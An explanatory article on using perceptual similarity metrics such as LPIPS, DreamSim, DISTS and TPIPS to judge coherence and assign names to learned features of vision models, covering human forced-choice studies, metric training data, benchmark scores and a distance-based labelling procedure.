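# Using LPIPS, DreamSim and other perceptual-similarity metrics to label the learned features of vision models

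## What it means to label a learned feature

A perceptual metric measures how alike two images look, and is built or tuned to match human judgements. LPIPS and DreamSim are two well-known examples. Researchers also use these metrics to study the internal features of vision models. A vision model learns thousands of features, far more than anyone can inspect by hand, and a metric can automate some of that work. Researchers can use it to score whether the images that activate a feature are alike, and to find the labelled photographs those images most resemble.

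Scoring how coherent a learned feature is does not identify what the feature represents, so naming it is a separate task. Most published work only scores features, and few studies use a metric to choose the names.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A vision model is a neural network that processes an image through a stack of layers. Much of the work in this area concerns GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, which sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled pictures. Each layer has many neurons, and each neuron responds to an image with a number called its activation. In a convolutional network such as GoogLeNet, a layer applies each detector at every position in the image, which produces a grid of activations called a channel or feature map. Researchers usually average the grid to get one number per channel for each image, and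 they often call the result a "unit".

Some units seem to stand for one thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cat and fox faces and also to car bodies.

The usual explanation is superposition. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, the visual world contains many more things worth detecting, and any one picture contains only a few of them. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with generated pictures, where adding the activations for an elephant to those for a pink ball gives a result close to the activations for a picture of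 both. According to the paper, the overlapping features remain recoverable if the number of neurons, M, exceeds a value on the order of K log(N/K), where N is the number of possible features and K is the most that can be present at once. With ten features present out of a million possible ones, that expression is about 115, so, ignoring constants, a layer of a few hundred neurons is more than large enough.

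If superposition is right, single neurons are often the wrong units to interpret. We can instead treat a layer's activations as coordinates in a space with one axis per neuron. A combination of neurons is then a direction in that space, and a picture's score along that direction is the dot product of the picture's activations and the direction. A learned feature is a neuron, channel or direction that we interpret as a single unit.

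Researchers commonly look for good directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder multiplies the activation vector y by a matrix, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero, producing a long vector z that is mostly zeros. A decoder then multiplies z by the dictionary Θ to rebuild y. Training minimises ‖y − Θz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many dictionary entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of Θ is a direction in activation space, and so a candidate feature.

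Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that an encoder as simple as a sparse autoencoder's cannot recover features as well as the theory allows, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity in the features that sparse autoencoders find. Neurons may not be worse units to label. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that certain neurons in language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. For vision, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) describes an exploratory test that used an automated score to compare the original units of one layer with features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic difference. Whichever unit a researcher chooses, someone still has to work out what it responds to.

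### How people get to see a feature

The simplest way to inspect a feature is to run a large set of photographs through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate the feature, and look at the highest-ranked ones, called the top-activating images. Real photographs are easy to interpret, but they often show the same things together. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its top-activating images would probably all show birds, and a viewer could not tell whether the unit responded to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind them.

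A synthesised visualisation is meant to avoid this problem. It is made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the feature's activation. In principle, the resulting image contains only what drives the feature. Olah and colleagues set such images beside top-activating photographs and captioned each pair with a question about what the feature detects: "Baseball—or stripes?", "Animal faces—or snouts?" In practice, an unconstrained search produces high-frequency noise that no photograph contains, so researchers add constraints to make the result look more natural. A single synthesised image may also show only part of what the feature responds to.

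One neuron in the same article shows how a plausible label can be wrong. A single synthesised image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of synthesised images included some without eyes, which suggested that it detected fur texture instead. The photographs that activated the neuron most strongly were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate it.

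### Coherent, predictable, and still without a name

A feature's top-activating images might be photographs of zebras and of people in striped shirts. A researcher can ask three separate questions about such a feature.

One question in labeling a feature is whether its images are coherent, meaning how alike they are. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) measures this by averaging the similarity between pairs of the feature's top five images. The result depends on the kind of similarity used. A set of striped zebras and striped shirts is not coherent if images count as alike only when they share a category label, but most people would see the stripes at once and call the set coherent, so we treat it as coherent.

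Predictability is how well an observer who has seen the example images can tell which new image activates the feature. Shown a pedestrian crossing and a bowl of soup, nearly anyone would pick the crossing, so the feature also meets this criterion.

Even perfect scores for coherence and predictability can't settle what to call a feature unless the test images distinguish between the candidate names. "Stripes" is the obvious semantic label here, but "black-and-white pattern" fits the zebras just as well, and it fits the shirts too if they are sailors' shirts. An observer with either name in mind picks the crossing over the soup, and so does an observer who has no name in mind but sees that the crossing goes with the other pictures. The two names lead to different predictions only for images that fit one name but not the other, such as a red-and-yellow awning or a chessboard.

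A feature can also have high predictability but low coherence. The top-activating images of the neuron for cats, foxes and cars do not look alike as a group, and no single word covers them, so an accurate label would have to be a list. Yet an observer who had seen both the animals and the cars among the examples could easily pick a new car over the soup.

Recent work on evaluation measures similar properties separately. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) has one measure for how easily a viewer can grasp the common theme of a feature's examples and another for whether the examples contain several distinct meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, measures an explanation's usefulness by how much more often people predict correctly with it than without it. It separately measures whether people give the explanation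 the same label, using Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic of agreement between two raters. Two people could both predict well and still have a low kappa.

### The forced-choice test

Most of the human evidence on vision features is about whether people can predict a feature's behaviour, and most of it comes from one experimental design. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict the behaviour of GoogLeNet's channels. They ran the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set through the network, ranked them by how strongly they activated each channel, and kept the images at the top and bottom of each ranking.

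In each trial, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the channel strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it weakly. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the middle, one from the strong end of the ranking and one from the weak end. The participant chooses the query that they think activates the channel strongly by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to it, which also records their confidence. There is no time limit, and the participant sees the correct answer after choosing. This is a two-alternative forced choice, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In some trials one of the queries is a copy of a reference image, and a participant who gets those wrong has probably stopped paying attention.

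For the zebra feature, the strong side would contain nine pictures of zebras and striped shirts, and the weak side might contain nine pictures of fog and bare walls. The queries might be the pedestrian crossing and the soup.

Ten people familiar with such networks took the first version, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthesised images, but performed close to chance without references. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants, which later made it reasonable to recruit participants online. In the same experiment, accuracy fell from 91% to 73% when participants saw one strongly activating photograph instead of the full eighteen images.

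Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that the 92% is a best case. They wanted an upper bound, so they took both queries from the extremes of the activation ranking, and the strongly activating query was always among the top 110 of the 50,000 images. A feature also responds more weakly to many ordinary images, and accuracy dropped steeply when Zimmermann and colleagues took queries from less extreme parts of the ranking in 2023.

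For labelling, the more serious limit is that participants never have to name the feature. The 2023 version asked only which set of reference images fits the query better, so participants could do the task without knowing what it was about. In the original study, the reference images for some channels shared clear object parts or shapes, but other channels had diverse reference images or matched no human concept. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and that they could not identify the reasons. In those cases participants could predict the channel, but probably no one could have named it.

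### The price of asking people

The design works, but it is expensive. For the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues moved the test to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compared nine vision models. Thirty people judged each unit. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Scoring 767 units cost at least 12,000 US dollars.

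GoogLeNet, a small network by present standards, has roughly seven thousand units. Testing all of them would take more than 200,000 responses and about 25,000 dollars, by the same team's estimate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that testing the 70 million units of 835 models would cost more than a billion dollars. The two estimates imply different prices per unit (about 3.60 dollars and over 14 dollars), but even at the lower price, testing all 70 million would cost some 250 million dollars. A researcher following a network's features through training would have to pay again for every snapshot. These costs cover only predictability scores. Names would presumably cost more, since someone has to write them and someone else has to reconcile "stripes" with "black-and-white pattern".

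Perceptual metrics are appealing, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel argue that a metric can replace human judges because its score for a unit correlates well with the score people give it. Others object that images can look alike without sharing a meaning, so a metric that groups zebras with striped shirts has found a resemblance but may have missed the concept. A third view is that labels should come from models that connect images with text, because a distance between two images doesn't provide any words.

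## How LPIPS and DreamSim measure image similarity

LPIPS and DreamSim both measure similarity as a distance, a single number that is small when two images look alike. The crudest such distance is the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixels, which often doesn't match how similar the images look to people. Shifting a photograph of a zebra sideways by the width of one stripe puts black pixels over white ones all over the animal, so the pixel distance is huge, although the picture looks much the same. Blurring, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), changes the look of a picture a lot but the pixel distance only a little.

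LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the activations that two images produce inside an existing neural network, usually one trained on ImageNet.

### LPIPS, step by step

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run both images through the same pretrained network and keep the activations from several layers. AlexNet and VGG, two older convolutional networks, supply five layers each.
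2. At each position in a layer's grid, collect the activations of all the channels into a vector and divide that vector by its length. After this, only the pattern across channels matters, and its overall strength drops out.
3. Subtract the second image's vector from the first image's vector at the same position, and multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
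5. Average over all positions in the layer, then sum over the layers.

As a formula:

d(A, B) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ)‖²

Here l runs over the layers and p over the Nₗ positions in layer l. The vectors aₗₚ and bₗₚ are the two images' activations after step 2, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

Suppose a network has one layer, one position and two channels, and two images produce the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so they normalise to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their difference is (−0.2, 0.2). Multiplying by channel weights of 1 and 0.5 gives (−0.2, 0.1). The squares are 0.04 and 0.01, so the distance is 0.05. With both weights at 1, it would be 0.08. The weights are applied before squaring, so halving a weight cuts that channel's contribution to a quarter.

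If every weight is 1, LPIPS amounts to a cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. In the example, the cosine of the angle is 0.96, so the distance is 2 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.08.

The weights come from human judgements. In the simplest version of LPIPS, the network stays fixed and training sets only these weights, 1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG. Zhang and colleagues did not allow negative weights, because a bigger difference in a channel should never make two images count as more similar. For AlexNet, about half of the weights ended up at zero. The share was higher in the early layers, with almost 80% at zero in the first layer and only 28% in the last.

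### The human data behind LPIPS

The judgements come from the BAPPS dataset (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph and two altered copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. This is again a two-alternative forced choice, and each one took about three seconds. Some alterations were ordinary damage such as noise, blur, colour shifts, warping and compression. Others were artefacts from 96 small neural networks, or the output of real software for tasks like sharpening video and colouring black-and-white pictures. The dataset has about 484,000 of these choices.

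Zhang and colleagues deliberately used small patches because people can compare pictures in many respects. They ask, for example, whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. A tiny patch rarely shows a whole recognisable object, so the picture's content doesn't sway the answer. That was sensible for judging image-processing software, but it is a drawback for labelling features, because a semantic label is supposed to capture the content.

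To fit its weights, LPIPS computes the distance from the original image to each of the two altered copies. A small network turns these distances into G, the predicted probability that people judge the second copy closer to the original. Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy, −h log G − (1 − h) log(1 − G), where h is 1 if people chose the second copy, 0 if they chose the first, and 0.5 if two judges split.

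For each test patch, a metric's score is the share of five human judges who agree with it. If four of the five choose one copy as more similar to the original, a metric that picks the same copy gets 80%. People score 73.9% by the same standard because they disagree with each other. When they split four to one, for example, two randomly chosen answers match 68% of the time.

Plain pixel differences scored 63.2%. SSIM and FSIM, two widely used hand-designed measures that compare local structure, scored 63.1% and 63.8%. AlexNet's activations scored 68.9% with no weights fitted to human data, and fitting the weights raised this to 69.8%. Most of the improvement over pixel differences therefore came from the pretrained network, and the human judgements added less than a point. Some training is necessary, since a network with random weights scored only 64.3%. The training doesn't need category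 labels, though, because a network trained on unlabelled images scored 68.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the whole network on the human judgements. This raised agreement on the kinds of damage in the training data, but on the output of real software the retrained AlexNet scored 64.3%, against 65.3% for the version that fitted only the weights on the network's features. Fitting a metric closely to one set of human judgements can make it worse at predicting another, as later happened with DreamSim.

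### DISTS and the problem of position

LPIPS compares each position in one image with the same position in the other. This works well for damaged copies of a single photograph, because they line up, but much less well for textures. Two photographs of the same lawn look nearly identical to a person even though the blades of grass are in different places.

*Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares a picture of grass with a heavily compressed copy and with another picture of the same grass. People rate the other picture as the better match, but LPIPS and seven other measures score the compressed copy as closer to the original.

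Their own metric, DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity), also uses VGG's activations, but it makes two comparisons for each channel. One concerns texture. It takes the channel's average activation over the whole image, μₓ for one image and μᵧ for the other, and computes

(2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)

where c₁ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result is 1 when the averages match. With averages of 2 and 4, and ignoring c₁, it is 16/20, or 0.8. The other comparison concerns structure and has the same form, with the covariance of the two feature maps on top and their variances underneath, so it falls when the same activations occur in different places. The DISTS distance is 1 minus a weighted sum of these terms. Ding and colleagues chose the weights to match human ratings of image quality and also to keep the distance small between patches of one texture.

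The averages of VGG's channels capture texture well. Ding and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until its channel averages matched those of a texture photograph. The result looked like the same kind of texture, even though they matched only 1,475 numbers, far fewer than the photograph has pixels.

The difference matters for a feature that responds to stripes. Its top-activating images might show zebras facing in all directions, and LPIPS penalizes every displaced stripe, while the texture half of DISTS does not.

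### DreamSim

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) compares images as wholes rather than position by position. It starts from three networks that each summarise an image as a single vector, called an embedding. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, OpenCLIP is an open-source counterpart of CLIP, and DINO learned from images without captions or labels. All three are vision transformers, which cut an image into squares and let information pass between any of them.

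DreamSim joins the three embeddings into one vector of 1,792 numbers. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be 0.04 apart. Layout affects the distance only to the extent that the networks have encoded it in the embedding, because the formula has no term for position in the image.

LPIPS and DreamSim also use the human data differently. Standard LPIPS keeps the network fixed and uses the data to train weights on top of it. DreamSim uses the data to change how its networks process an image, through LoRA, a method that adds a small number of adjustable parameters to a large network. About 0.67% of each model's parameters change.

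### The NIGHTS triplets

DreamSim was trained on NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity), a set of image triplets. Fu and colleagues wanted the images in each triplet to differ in more than noise and blur, but less than images of unrelated subjects do. They gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "An image of a" followed by a category name, and generated three images from each prompt, one as the reference and two as the options. A little over half of the categories came from ImageNet, and the rest from collections of scenes, foods, flowers and everyday objects. Images from the same prompt might differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or the number of items.

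Workers on Mechanical Turk saw triplets, each made up of a reference image and two options, and chose the option more similar to the reference. Over ten rounds of judging, a triplet left the pool as soon as one reliable worker disagreed with the earlier votes. Workers counted as unreliable if they failed to pick an exact copy of the reference in a check question, and about a fifth of participants failed a check. Of 100,000 triplets, 20,019 remained, with an average of seven unanimous votes each. The process took nearly 478,000 judgements and cost about 4,800 dollars.

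Fu and colleagues filtered so strictly because they wanted judgements that people make instantly and consistently, without deciding which aspect of the images to compare. In a separate test, they flashed images for half a second and asked people whether two of them were identical. Metrics that agreed with people on one test tended to agree with them on the other, so the similarity judgements probably aren't an artefact of how the question was asked.

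The filtering removes triplets that divide people, as often happens when one option matches the reference in colour and the other in pose. A high score on NIGHTS therefore shows that a metric gets the clear cases right, but doesn't measure how it handles contested ones. NIGHTS and BAPPS scores are also on different scales, because people reach only 73.9% on BAPPS, while the filtering ensures that they agree with one another on NIGHTS.

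Training uses a hinge loss. Let d₀ and d₁ be the distances from the reference to the two options, and let ȳ be +1 if people chose the second option and −1 if they chose the first. The loss is

max(0, 0.05 − (d₀ − d₁)ȳ)

If people chose the second option and the distances are 0.30 and 0.28, the metric ranks the options correctly, but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training.

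### How the metrics score on NIGHTS

Fu and colleagues tested each metric on triplets that they had held back from training.

| Metric | Agreement with people on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| Pixel differences (PSNR) | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| CLIP, best version | 83.1% |
| DISTS | 86.0% |
| OpenCLIP, best version | 87.6% |
| DINO, best version | 90.1% |
| CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO joined, untuned | 90.8% |
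| DreamSim | 96.2% |

DISTS does much better than LPIPS here, although both use older convolutional networks. A likely reason is that DISTS tolerates differences in position, since two generated pictures of a dog won't line up. But the two metrics also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Training on human judgements improved DreamSim more than LPIPS. Tuning raised the joined networks' accuracy on the test triplets from 90.8% to 96.2%, cutting errors by more than half. Part of that gain must come from training on images similar to the test images, because the training and test triplets came from the same generator and filtering process.

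*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) provides an independent comparison on textures. It used 10,000 pairs of image crops to test whether each metric rates two crops of the same real texture as more similar than a real crop and a computer-generated imitation. DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS, even though DISTS was designed with textures in mind.

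### Which attributes drive DreamSim

Fu and colleagues tested what DreamSim responds to by removing one attribute at a time from the NIGHTS images and counting how often the metric's choice changed. Flipping the reference image left to right changed the fewest choices, while removing colour, shading or structure changed more. Replacing the foreground object with random noise changed more choices than replacing the background. These tests compare DreamSim with itself, so they show what the metric depends on, which may differ from what people depend on.

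They also took 10,000 random triplets of ordinary photographs from COCO, where annotators have outlined and named the contents of each picture, and measured how often simple rules made the same choice as each metric. A rule that picks the image with the more similar mix of colours matched LPIPS 65.3% of the time, DreamSim 58.4% and OpenCLIP 54.1%. A rule based on how much of the picture each kind of object (people, animals, furniture and so on) fills matched DreamSim 58.7% of the time and LPIPS 53.8%. The same rule applied to background material such as sky and road matched DreamSim 59.5% of the time and LPIPS 61.3%.

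DreamSim depends on colour less than LPIPS, an older metric, but more than OpenCLIP, one of the large networks it is built from. It also gives foreground objects more influence than LPIPS does. But guessing would already match a metric's choices 50% of the time, so none of these rules explains much of any metric's behaviour.

The evidence on layout and pose is mostly visual. Fu and colleagues found that, in the image pairs on which DreamSim and the other metrics disagreed most, DreamSim gave larger distances for major changes in pose, colour or content, and smaller ones for fine changes in structure, such as the width of the cells in a honeycomb. When they generated images to match a target image's embedding, those generated with DreamSim kept the target's layout and colours better than those generated with DINO or OpenCLIP.

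### What the training data leave out

All three images in a NIGHTS triplet come from the same prompt, so each choice is between two images of the same kind of thing, such as two dogs or two teapots. The training never rewards DreamSim for placing a zebra nearer to another zebra than to a striped shirt. BAPPS is narrower still, since both options are distorted copies of one patch. Neither metric was trained to judge whether two images share a meaning. Any sensitivity to meaning comes from the underlying networks, and DreamSim's networks, two of which learned from captions, capture more of it than AlexNet does.

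Tuning on NIGHTS seems to make models somewhat less sensitive to object category. Fu and colleagues tested their models on THINGS, a dataset in which people see pictures of three different objects and pick the odd one out, mostly by category. CLIP and OpenCLIP did best before tuning, and tuning reduced agreement with people. On BAPPS, where the images have low-level distortions, tuning improved agreement for nearly every model.

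Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics*, found a larger drop on a similar test, where the metric had to pick out which of three images came from a different broad category. Plain CLIP scored 71.3% and a single-network version of DreamSim scored 61.4%, compared with 33% for guessing. This tuned version also did worse than plain CLIP at finding photographs of the same landmark in a large collection, scoring 38.0 against 43.8 on the benchmark's accuracy measure. The full DreamSim, which uses three networks, may lose less.

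Other results show that DreamSim retains a good deal of information about what an image depicts. Fu and colleagues used it to classify photographs by finding the most similar labelled ones. On ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set of household-object photographs, its accuracy reached 30.9%, against 22.5% for OpenCLIP. On part of ImageNet, it came within one or two percentage points of DINO, which had been trained on ImageNet. A common mistake was to retrieve an image that looked like the photograph but belonged to another category. This mistake is a problem for labelling because the retrieved image's category would become the label.

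*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) takes a more favourable view of DreamSim, treating it as a measure of semantic similarity. The researchers generated new versions of scenes from partial information about the originals and asked people whether each version was the same as its original. A small DreamSim distance predicted the answer "same", but pixel similarity did not. This supports using DreamSim to predict what people will accept as the same scene. However, each new version was an attempt to recreate a particular scene, so appearance and meaning mostly changed together, and the result can't show whether DreamSim was measuring appearance or meaning.

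Nearly all of these metrics fail to detect some kinds of similarity. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) tested whether metrics can detect that two images share a relation between their parts when the parts themselves differ. LPIPS scored 4.56, DINO 5.14 and CLIP 5.91, while a model trained for this purpose scored 6.77. Tuning the existing metrics did not raise their scores to that level.

### Newer metrics

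DreamSim no longer leads on every test of human similarity judgements, though two strong rivals from 2025 and 2026 score slightly lower than it does on its own benchmark.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, retrained CLIP so that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels barely move an image's embedding. They wanted to make the metric harder to fool, but the retraining also brought it closer to human judgement. Without any training on similarity judgements, their best robust CLIP scored 92.3% on NIGHTS, above the 90.8% of DreamSim's three untuned networks. They hypothesise that the retraining suppresses details people can't see and leaves features that are closer to shape and meaning.

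After tuning on NIGHTS, one of their single-network models scored 75.1% on BAPPS, compared with 73.1% for DreamSim. On NIGHTS, the best of these models scored 95.7% and DreamSim scored 96.2%. That gap is about ten triplets in a test set of roughly 2,000, and about as large as the variation Fu and colleagues saw when they trained DreamSim five times, with an average of 95.9%. Croce and colleagues describe NIGHTS as "of limited difficulty", and with scores this high it can do little to distinguish good metrics from one another.

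They ran one experiment that resembles labelling. They sorted photographs into safe, borderline and pornographic by giving each one the label of the most similar image in a set of 1,500 labelled pictures. After tuning on NIGHTS, their robust CLIP's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 78.4% on safe photographs and from 92.2% to 85.0% on pornographic ones. DreamSim, which is also tuned on NIGHTS, scored 88.6% and 95.6% respectively. So tuning on NIGHTS doesn't always harm labelling, but a model that scores better on NIGHTS may not label images more accurately.

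The other rival, TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity), drops the assumption that two images have one true degree of similarity. It takes two images and a phrase naming the aspect to compare. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*. They collected about a million judgements on triplets of generated images, in which people picked the odd one out overall and then for single aspects such as lighting, pose or background. They then used these judgements to tune a model that reads both images and text.

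The table below shows the paper's tests of LPIPS, DreamSim and TPIPS. The first two columns cover forced choices between two options, where guessing gives 50%. The last two use the paper's own odd-one-out triplets, where guessing gives 33%.

| Metric | BAPPS | NIGHTS | Odd one out, overall | Odd one out, named aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 68.4% | 76.4% | 53.9% | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 96.2% | 65.1% | 50.5% |
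| TPIPS | 67.3% | 94.0% | 66.5% | 64.1% |

Scores like these can only be compared within one paper, because the same metric can score differently on the same dataset in another. LPIPS scores 76.4% on NIGHTS here but 70.7% in the DreamSim paper, and DreamSim scores 68.3% on BAPPS here but 73.1% in Croce and colleagues' work.

DreamSim and TPIPS score about the same on overall similarity, and each leads on the data closest to its own training. The large difference is in the last column, which covers similarity in a particular aspect. LPIPS and DreamSim can't do well there because they return the same distance whichever aspect someone asks about. Two people agree with each other only 67.5% of the time on these judgments. General-purpose AI models don't close the gap either. The best one Wang and colleagues tried, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.4% when it rated the images in pairs, as the metrics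 do.

Wang and colleagues suggest that TPIPS could help systems that characterise the features of neural networks. It would suit the zebras and striped shirts, which share a pattern and little else. But it takes much more computation than LPIPS or DreamSim, and it doesn't separate aspects cleanly. When they used it to compare images by number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of anything else. Someone also has to name the aspect in advance. For an unlabelled feature, the aspect isn't known, so a researcher would have to try "pattern", "colour", "shape" and other candidates in turn to find the one for which TPIPS rates the images as most similar.

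## How image distances are turned into labels

A perceptual metric returns only a distance, so the words for a label have to come from somewhere else. The simplest method takes them from a reference set of images that people have already labelled. If a feature's top-activating images are close to the reference images labelled "zebra", the researcher gives the feature that label.

No standard method exists for turning image distances into labels for learned features. Researchers have to combine parts that exist separately, some of them in work on image generation and photograph classification.

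### The procedure

1. Run a large set of images through the network and collect those that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Crop each image to the region that activates the feature, or keep it whole.
3. Measure how alike the top-activating images are. If they are too different, stop, because one label won't cover them.
4. Measure the distance from each top-activating image to each candidate label's reference images.
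5. Combine the distances into one number per label.
6. Assign the label with the smallest number, or no label if even that number is too large.

In symbols, let d(xᵢ, c) be the distance from top-activating image xᵢ to label c, and let A be the rule for combining distances. The chosen label is

ĉ = argmin_c A(d(x₁, c), …, d(x_M, c))

where argmin means the label that makes the expression smallest. The researcher accepts ĉ only if its combined distance is no greater than a threshold τ.

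The first three steps measure coherence, and naming begins at step 4. The metric only partly determines the label, which can also change with the choice of reference set, rule A and threshold.

### One feature, two possible labels

The table shows the results of five rules for an invented feature with three top-activating images. The images are at distances of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.70 from "zebra", and 0.40, 0.42 and 0.38 from "striped fabric". The weighted mean uses activation strengths of 10, 9 and 4.

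| Rule for combining distances | Zebra | Striped fabric | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest single image | 0.30 | 0.38 | zebra |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.40 | striped fabric |
| Median | 0.35 | 0.40 | zebra |
| Mean weighted by activation | 0.39 | 0.40 | zebra |
| Farthest image | 0.70 | 0.42 | striped fabric |

Every row uses the same images and metric. The first two images probably show zebras, and the third shows something else with stripes, perhaps a shirt. "Striped fabric" is the closer label for only one of the three images, but it has the lower mean distance because it is not far from any of them.

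Which label is better depends on why the third image activates the feature. If the feature responds to stripes, "striped fabric" is more accurate, although it is wrong about the zebras. If the feature responds to zebras and the shirt activates it weakly by accident, "zebra" is right. The distances can't distinguish these cases, but they do show that the decision is close, so it would be sensible to report both labels.

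The nearest-image rule has one published use with learned features, which was to measure how predictable they are, not to label them. In their 2023 study of interpretable features, Klindt and colleagues applied LPIPS to the forced-choice test by picking the query image most similar to any one of the nine strongly activating reference images. The rule suits prediction, even for a polysemantic feature, because a new image only has to resemble one of the examples. It is riskier for labeling because a label is supposed to cover all the images, and the rule ignores all but the best match.

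### Cropping and weighting

Comparing whole photographs of birds can lead to the wrong label for a feature that responds to feathers, because the metric also compares the beaks and the sky. In a convolutional network, the grid of activations shows roughly where the feature is active, so a researcher can cut that region out of each photograph and compare only the crops.

Cropping can introduce errors of its own. A tight crop of a zebra's flank looks a lot like striped cloth, so cropping moves the image closer to "striped fabric" and further from "zebra". The reference images also need similar crops, or the metric will compare a close-up with a full scene. This mismatch is especially bad for LPIPS, which compares images position by position.

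Another option is to keep the whole image and change how much each kind of difference counts. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) does this for neurons that prefer one category but also respond to some images outside it. To explain such a response, the method finds the most similar image inside the preferred category. It measures similarity as the cosine between the two images' activations in a convolutional network, after multiplying each activation by a weight for how much it contributes to predicting the neuron's response:

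s(x₁, x₂) = ⟨a₁ ⊙ w, a₂ ⊙ w⟩ / (‖a₁ ⊙ w‖ ‖a₂ ⊙ w‖)

Suppose the network has one activation for stripes and one for grass. A zebra in a field gives (3, 4), a striped shirt gives (3, 0) and a cow in a field gives (0, 4). Without weights, the zebra image's cosine similarity is 0.6 to the shirt and 0.8 to the cow, because its grass activation is larger than its stripe activation. For a neuron that depends mainly on stripes, multiplying the stripe activations by 1 and the grass activations by 0.25 changes the similarities to 0.95 for the shirt and 0.32 for the cow.

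LPIPS and DreamSim use the same weights for every feature. Fitting the weights to each feature would fix the problem of the grass, but it would also remove the main reason for using a perceptual metric, which is the evidence that it matches human judgement. That evidence applies to the metric with its original weights, so a reweighted version would need to be tested again.

### How many reference images to consult

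The reference set may contain hundreds of zebra images, so the distance from an image to the label "zebra" has to summarize many distances. A researcher can use the distance to the nearest zebra image or the average distance to all of them. Another option is to find the k nearest reference images, whatever their labels, and choose the most common label among them.

*Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) tested voting on ordinary photographs. The researchers stored the embeddings of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and classified each new photograph by the labels of its nearest neighbours. They used embeddings from DINOv2, a successor to one of DreamSim's component networks, and compared them by cosine distance, with no tuning on human similarity judgements.

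Copying the label of the single nearest image gave the right answer 81.1% of the time. Voting among several neighbours raised this to between 83.2% and 83.6%, depending on how the votes were weighted. When every neighbour had an equal vote, accuracy eventually fell as the number of neighbours grew, because distant ones counted for too much. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this by weighting each neighbour by 1/(2 + rank), so that farther neighbours counted for less.

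The size of the reference set affected accuracy much more than the voting rule did. Accuracy was about 59% with one stored image per category and kept rising with more images. A small hand-picked reference set therefore lowers accuracy, at least when the labels are as numerous and finely divided as ImageNet's thousand categories.

When Geirhos and colleagues added stored images of 64 new categories, accuracy on the original thousand changed by no more than 0.04 percentage points, and about 87% of photographs from the new categories got the right label. But the new categories came from a collection designed not to overlap with ImageNet, so the test didn't cover overlapping labels such as "zebra", "striped" and "black and white", which a vocabulary for features would have to contain.

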